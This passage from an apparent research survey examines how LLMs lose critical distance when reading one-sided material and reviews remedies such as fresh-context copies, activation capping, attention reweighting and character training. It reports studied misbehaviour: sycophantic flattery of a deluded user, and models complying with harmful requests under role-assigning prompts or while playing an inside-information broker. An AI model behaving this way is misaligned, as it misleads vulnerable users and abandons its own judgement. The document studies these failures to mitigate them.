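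More recent work replaces the rewritten message with a fresh copy of the model. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* compares decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, made with and without the person's race and gender. Including this information changed GPT-4.1's log odds of answering yes by 3.85 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 98% or 2%. Telling the model to ignore the information increased the difference to 4.64, and asking how it would have decided without knowing increased it to 9.24. When the conversation also contained a redacted version and the model was told to judge only that, the difference was 7.25. Some of these instructions made the model favour particular groups less, but all of them moved its answers further from those it gave without the information.

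The researchers then let the models send a question to a copy with an empty context. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option in only 24% of cases, and a third of its messages to the copy revealed the person's gender through pronouns. Models mostly accepted the answer from a properly blinded copy, but sometimes overruled it in the user's favour. In the tenants' case, therefore, the mediator, rather than the model that has read the letters, should send the question to the fresh copy and read the answer.

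Redaction is harder in a dispute than in a loan application. Race should not affect a loan decision, so deleting it loses nothing. In the dispute, the association's letters mix opinions with evidence, and it matters who says what. The mediator also can't hide which party is which, because only one of them pays rent.

### A reviewer with a fresh context

The mediator could let the exposed model write the assessment and have a fresh copy check it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision P, the share of reported errors that are real, with recall R, the share of real errors found:

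F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A fresh copy that saw only the finished text scored 28.6%, significantly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the text. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh copy. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the fresh copy had a clear advantage over a single review too, but this disappeared when Song excluded a run with unverifiable records. The fresh copies also wrote in English and the original sessions in Korean, so context was not the only difference.

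The result for omissions matters most to the mediator. Fresh reviewers found only 19% of omissions, about the same as the 20% found by a single review in the original session. A reviewer who sees only the assessment cannot know about the key, and will probably approve a fluent text that leaves it out.

### One model reads, another judges

Many agent systems already separate reading from deciding. A main model gives a subagent a task, the subagent works in its own context, and only its result comes back. In *CORPGEN* (2026), for example, a research agent browses the web and returns a structured report, while its intermediate reasoning never enters the main model's context. This separation is meant to save space and avoid confusion between tasks, and it does not test whether the report is less biased than the pages it draws on. Opinions shifted less after research than after reading, but this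 is at best indirect evidence that the report is less biased.

*AOrchestra* (2026) tested subagents on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and varied how much of the earlier history they received. Subagents did best when the main model selected the relevant history for them. Those given no history lacked important details from earlier steps, and those given all of it received too much irrelevant material.

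A judge who sees only extracts depends on whoever chose them. If the model reading the full file has already adopted the association's idea of what the dispute is about, it may leave the locked door out of its notes as a detail about building access. Extracts also hide patterns that someone who reads all 60 letters may notice, for example that the letters repeat one person's phrases, or that nobody complained about the contractor until March.

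Having two models read each page reduces the risk of omissions. If one reader misses a given fact 10% of the time, its chance of catching all ten facts on a page is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Two independent readers both miss a given fact only 1% of the time, so the chance that every fact is caught by at least one of them rises to 90%. The two readers should come from different developers, since copies of one model tend to miss the same facts.

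The judge could also keep access to the originals. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes systems that store long material outside the context and give the model only short references to it. If the list included page numbers, the judge could open the minutes of 14 January without reading 300 pages. Opening a page would expose the judge to the association's prose again, but one page should have less effect than the whole file.

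### Opposing documents

All these methods still start from one party's papers. If the mediator also asks the landlord for his, the model can compare two accounts.

Opposing material seems to weaken the effect of repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models one document in favour of an answer and one against it, then added more on one side. The additions still changed answers, but less than when the model had only its prior knowledge to weigh against them. Paraphrases of the same document lost their effect sooner than new documents did. Sixty letters making the same accusation should therefore influence a model less once the landlord's reply is in the context.

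The order of sources can still matter, and its effect varies between models. *The SMeL Test* (2025) had models answer questions from sources that contradicted each other. Llama 3.3 70B was 9 to 24 percentage points more accurate when the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came before a Reddit post than when it came after. GPT-4o was 7 to 22 points less accurate with *Britannica* first, and order had no clear effect on o3-mini. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), which used biomedical questions, adding a wrong document to a correct one made models less certain of the right answer, especially when the wrong document came first.

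So no single order will suit every model. The mediator could run the assessment equally often with each side's papers first. If the model attributes 70% of the delay to the landlord in one order and 50% in the other, the order accounts for the 20-point difference. The average, 60%, removes the effect of order but may still be wrong.

A model may also choose between two accounts without mentioning that they conflict. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) found that position alone did not explain these silent choices, since the model followed the second document 50% of the time in one order and 52% in the other. The mediator should therefore ask for a list of contradictions before a conclusion.

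These experiments used short documents, mostly with known answers, so they do not show what happens when one side submits 300 pages and the other 20. Cutting the association's file to 20 pages would balance the lengths but discard evidence, so it seems better to turn both files into lists of facts and accept that one list will be longer.

### Should the two sides debate?

The mediator could instead have one model argue for the tenants and another for the landlord. Ko and Geiping cite earlier work in which debate between models improved factual accuracy. But in their own debates, a few models moved away from the side they had to defend, so the more easily influenced model might weaken its party's case regardless of the facts.

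Part of the problem may be that models react to who made an argument. Song cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which removing the speakers' identities from a debate cut one model's identity bias from 0.608 to 0.024. A simpler precaution is to have two copies of the model each write the case for one side once, in separate contexts, and have a third copy compare them. This keeps the first two from influencing each other, though it also means they can't answer each other's objections.

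### A judgement recorded before reading

Before anyone opens the file, the mediator can write down the questions the assessment must answer and have a fresh copy of the model give a first judgement from the page of agreed facts. Like a fieldworker's dated notes, these provide an earlier record to compare with the assessment. The questions help detect a change of framing. If one of them is whether tenants may withhold the rent increase and the assessment does not mention it, the omission is easy to see. Comparing the assessment with the first judgement shows whether the conclusion has changed.

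The model should still be able to revise its first judgement, however. Shapira and colleagues found that models' deference to users and their willingness to accept well-supported information tend to go together. They warn that a remedy for sycophancy may merely make a model stubborn.

To find out whether a change in judgement is justified, the mediator can ask which facts caused it and give only those facts, along with the agreed page, to another fresh copy. If that copy also changes its judgement, the facts are probably sufficient. If it doesn't, something else in the letters may have caused the change, or the list of facts may be incomplete.

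The self-blinding experiment comes closest to testing this, because it gave models a judgement made without the biasing information and recorded whether they accepted it. But that judgement came from a copy of the model answering a short question, not from a record made before a long reading, and the experiment did not fix any criteria in advance.

### The tenants' case, step by step

The table combines these methods into one procedure. A step is "supported" if an experiment found a benefit on a related task, "plausible" if related results suggest it would help, and "untested" if it is based only on reasoning.

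| Step | What the mediator does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down the questions: why the heating was off for nineteen days, and whether tenants may withhold the increase | Untested |
| 2 | Has fresh copies judge the page of agreed facts, in 20 separate runs | Plausible |
| 3 | Asks the landlord for his letters and the contractor's records | Plausible |
| 4 | Has two different models read each 50-page part in a new context and list facts with source, exact words and page | Plausible |
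| 5 | Gives the questions and the combined list, but not the letters, to a fresh judge | Supported for short texts |
| 6 | Repeats the judgement with each side's facts first | Plausible |
| 7 | Has a fresh reviewer check the draft against the list and open the original pages | Plausible |
| 8 | Compares the result with the first judgement and tests the reason for each change | Untested |

In step 2, the copies might blame the landlord for most of the delay, because the agreed facts do not mention the key. In step 4, a model reading pages 151 to 200 finds the minutes on page 160 and lists the contractor's two visits, the locked door and the chair's key, with the association as the source. The landlord's papers might also include an invoice that dates the visits to 10 and 13 January.

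The judge in step 5 can then report that the contractor could not get in on two dates, and that the papers contain no explanation of why the repair took until 25 January. The first finding weakens the association's case, and the second may weaken the landlord's. The judge also has to answer the question about the rent, which the association's framing would have left out. In step 8, a fresh copy that receives only the agreed facts and the minutes should blame the landlord less for the days before 14 January. The mediator personally reads page 160 before using the assessment.

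Step 4 is the weakest point, because a fact that both readers miss will reach the judge only if the other side's papers contain it. So in step 7, the reviewer should also read some pages that produced no entries.

A tester could compare the whole procedure with a single model that reads everything and writes the assessment in one session, counting the omissions from each as in the loyalty test described earlier. The tester should also repeat the comparison with individual steps removed, since eight steps take far more work than one reading and some may contribute nothing.

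## Can changes inside the model keep it steady?

The mediator's eight steps change only what a model reads. Someone with access to the model's parameters can also intervene inside it by adjusting its activations while it writes, changing how it distributes attention, or training it further. Switching off the attention heads behind contextual entrainment, described earlier, is one such intervention. Further training resembles an ethnographer's preparation before fieldwork, but ethnographers have no equivalent of adjusting activations.

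### Keeping activations near the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* introduced activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the Assistant end of the axis. A model calculates in successive stages called layers. After each selected layer, a program applies this rule:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the layer's activations, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the threshold. Suppose v has length 1, the projection is 2 and the threshold is 5. Then min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, so the program adds 3v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is already 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Despite its name, the cap is therefore a lower limit, and it changes the activations only along the axis.

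The researchers chose the threshold from the projections of 912,000 replies that models had given as the Assistant or in a role. They tried four percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harmful replies and preserving ability. This value is close to the average for the Assistant's own replies, so the cap probably changes many ordinary replies as well as drifted ones.

The researchers had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

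They tested these settings on 1,100 harmful requests combined with the kind of role-assigning system prompt described earlier. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, so a model that had complied with 80% of the requests would still comply with about 32%. The researchers found no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But they seem to have used these same tests to choose the settings, so the trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving abilities might be less favourable on new ones.

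They also replayed a few conversations with the cap in place. In one, a user became convinced they had uncovered a hidden truth about AI consciousness, and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" without the cap, but with it hedged its claims and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. This drop in sycophancy is the study's most relevant result for loyalty, but it comes from a single conversation that the researchers picked.

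Ordinary questions can have a similar effect. In another conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered unethical requests. After the user asked for several plain explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range without a cap, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

The researchers worked only with open models, none of which was a leading model or had been trained to reason step by step. Leins and colleagues point out that users of closed models cannot make such changes. A mediator who uses a commercial assistant would depend on its developer to add a cap.

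Even then, if the model argues the association's case in the tenants' dispute like a calm lawyer, its projection might be 6, and the cap would change nothing.

### Giving the instruction more attention

To counter the loss of attention they had measured, Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax in 2024. It raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. For a token with attention weight α, the new weights are

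in the system prompt: α′ = α · πᵏ/π

elsewhere: α′ = α · (1 − πᵏ)/(1 − π)

If the system prompt receives 4% of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to √0.04, or 20%. Each of its tokens then receives five times as much attention as before, and every other token about 17% less. In the earlier example, the same setting would raise the 60-token instruction's share from 0.05% to about 2.2%.

The researchers tested split-softmax on Llama 2 70B in 16-turn conversations. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and with a technique that runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. Stronger settings of all three methods made the model follow the system prompt better but lowered its accuracy on exam questions. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax was at least as good as the alternatives overall. But repetition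 worked better late in the conversation, which is the part that matters for long tasks, and it requires no access to the model's attention.

Robinette and colleagues went further with Instruction-Guided Attention. It calculates attention over the instruction and over the rest of the context separately, then mixes the two results:

a = 0.6 · a(instruction) + 0.4 · a(context)

The instruction's result thus always has a weight of 60%, whether the context holds a thousand tokens or 120,000.

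To test this, the researchers used conversations in which the assistant obeyed a rule until breaking it once, five turns before the end. The table shows how often the last reply obeyed the rule, averaged over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns.

| Method | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 46.43% |
| Instruction-Guided Attention | 40.95% | 83.12% |
| Repeating the rule after a violation | 63.33% | 77.62% |
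| Summarising the conversation and restating the rule | 60.95% | 79.40% |

Compliance rose by 79% on the larger model compared with using no method, but fell on the smaller one, mainly because it often gave evasive answers, which seldom followed the rule. Simply repeating the rule produced most of the gain on the larger model and also helped the smaller one.

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that, despite its name, works on the text the model receives. It stores standing instructions apart from the conversation and supplies them again with each new input. In the paper's example, a single illustrative conversation, the user wants every reply to begin with the letter "r". With the system, the model obeyed at turn 1, failed at turn 4 and obeyed again at turn 10, when an ordinary version still failed.

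Robinette and colleagues tested only rules that a program can check. Neutrality is different, because a model can pay more attention to the word "neutral" and still not know which facts a neutral assessment needs. A fixed weight of 60% for the instruction also leaves less for the file, and the researchers did not test whether a model could still find one sentence on page 160.

### Rewarding consistency

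Training can help a model hold a role more steadily, without any intervention while it generates text. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a patient, a student or a chat partner. Models without this training play these roles badly. For instance, a simulated patient with depression may be "cured" after a few kind words from the therapist.

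The researchers had another model judge each line of dialogue and used the verdict as a reward. Their main measure was the share of lines that fit the role description:

C = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ)

Here P is the description, rₜ is the line at turn t, T is the number of lines, and J is 1 if the line fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. A patient with 9 fitting lines out of 10 scores 0.9. At each turn, the training used the whole earlier conversation.

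The researchers report that this reduced inconsistency by over 55%. It is unclear how they arrived at that figure, because for the separate roles they report increases in consistency of 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. Consistency also stayed high in longer conversations, and human raters confirmed the improvement. In the tests of the measures, these raters agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, so consistency is partly a matter of opinion.

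Two further measures show that a model can avoid contradicting itself and still fit its role poorly. One checks whether a line contradicts any earlier line, and the other checks whether answers inferred from the dialogue still match the role description. Before training, Llama's chat partner scored 0.99 for not contradicting itself but only 0.62 for fitting its description. An assessment of the tenants' dispute could likewise be free of contradictions because it left out the locked door throughout.

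Models trained with newer methods hold a role for longer. *OSPD* (2026) trained models on their own long conversations so they could learn to recover from small departures from the role. The table gives its scores for persona consistency.

| Training method | After 10 turns | After 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example dialogues | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 |
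| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 |

The benefit extended somewhat beyond the 40 turns of the training conversations. This does not show that it would extend to a 300-page file, which differs from a conversation in more than length.

### Training a character

A mediator needs an assistant with a steady character of its own, which differs somewhat from a model that can play a patient. Developers do not publish every detail of how they train that character. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete method and applies it to three small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

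They first wrote a constitution for each character, made up of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character, for example, finds thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious subjects. A larger model then answered questions in character, while the model in training answered them without instructions. Training made the in-character answers more likely and the other answers less likely.

In the last stage, the model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers trained it on these texts too, to teach it details the constitution had left open. The method might therefore remedy the incomplete character that nostalgebraist described.

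The researchers tested whether the character had changed by looking at how the models behaved, not at how they described themselves. They had each model silently choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and answer a user's question accordingly. Another model then guessed the choice from the answer. From 25,000 such answers, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how often the model preferred them. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training and at 0.87 afterwards, so training on the same constitution had made the models more alike.

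The trained characters also held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters produced by a system prompt or by steering did. The models lost little or no general ability. But the researchers did not test the models on long, one-sided documents, so their results don't show whether a trained character keeps its judgement in the mediator's situation.

### Does a steadier character judge more independently?

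Each of these methods holds something constant, such as a position on an axis, obedience to a rule or a set of traits. Using them to counter a model's loss of critical distance assumes that its independent judgement will stay constant too.

A model's independence depends on which traits training makes stable. One of the eleven characters that Maiya and colleagues trained is a sycophant that always agrees, heaps praise on the user and excuses mistakes. The better the training works, the more reliably this assistant would confirm a mediator's mistaken suspicion. Another character is candid and tells hard truths, which should help a mediator more. The researchers also say that their method changes how a model speaks more than what it says. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style.

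In the steering experiment by Ding and colleagues described earlier, restoring a model's position on the axis did not even restore its register. They pushed Qwen 3 32B towards the Assistant at layer 32, at three strengths, and the register score fell by 0.24 points. The two measures had a correlation of −0.80, but this apparently rests on only four points, including the one without a push. With four points in random order, a rank correlation at least that negative occurs one time in six.

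The result shows that this push failed, but it is weaker evidence against capping. Ding and colleagues changed one layer in the middle of the model, whereas the successful cap covered eight later layers. They also added the same amount at every token, while a cap acts only on tokens below the threshold. Applying the cap at layers 46 to 53 in the same coding sessions would be a fairer test of capping.

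Models can also keep describing their role correctly while their behaviour drifts, as *Stable Personas* (2026) found across seven models. Training a model to describe itself as impartial might therefore change its description without making it behave impartially.

A tester could settle this for a given remedy by running the loyalty test described earlier with and without it. Suppose a cap removes the angry words but only reduces the tilt towards whoever wrote the file from 0.20 to 0.19. The cap would then have steadied the persona but barely changed the judgement. A fall to 0.05 would support the assumption that steadying the persona also steadies the judgement. Nobody seems to have run this test on any of the methods in this section.

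Developers could also train for judgement directly. They could include the statement "I report the facts that damage the side whose papers I have read" in a constitution and train the model on one-sided files with known omissions. This would be closer to what an ethnographer learns in a methods course than training the model to have a calm or caring manner. The model might still learn to mention one damaging fact in every assessment as a formality, so testers would need new files in which the number of such facts varies.

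### What a firm hold can cost

The simplest way to keep a model's judgement steady is to stop it from learning from what it reads. A model that gave the same assessment before and after reading the tenants' file would have no tilt, but it would also have ignored thirty dated temperature readings. Similarly, Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes, such as a patient feeling better after good therapy.

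*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) offers a test of whether a model revises what it has learned about its user only in response to good evidence, and not to mere pressure. Each dialogue first establishes some facts about the user, then introduces passing moods or ambiguous remarks, and finally pressures the model to abandon what it knows. Depending on the case, the right response may be to keep the earlier view, resist the pressure, ask a question, answer cautiously or adapt. A similar test for the mediator could include the temperature readings and an angry letter with no new facts, and only the readings should change the model's view.

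Holding a model firmly in place can also make it worse at writing in a requested voice. Such requests move the model away from the Assistant end, and a cap would counteract that movement. The researchers who developed the cap tested emotional intelligence but not creative writing. In their broker example, the capped model still took on the role while steering the user towards legal alternatives, which suggests that it can still adopt other voices to some extent. It is unclear whether it could write the association a convincingly angry letter.

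Training can have the same side effect. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Models trained this way solved them about equally well whichever of 16 personas they were given, but they could become worse at staying in character. A model asked to explain a problem as a kindergartener might give a correct solution that no kindergartener would write. Some of the evidence comes from comparing model families, which also differ in other ways, so training may not be the only cause.

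One practical advantage of a cap over training is that a developer can switch it off. The same model could write the association's letter without a cap and, in a separate context, assess the dispute with one. Training changes the parameters used for both tasks, so it would have to teach the model when to keep its own voice.
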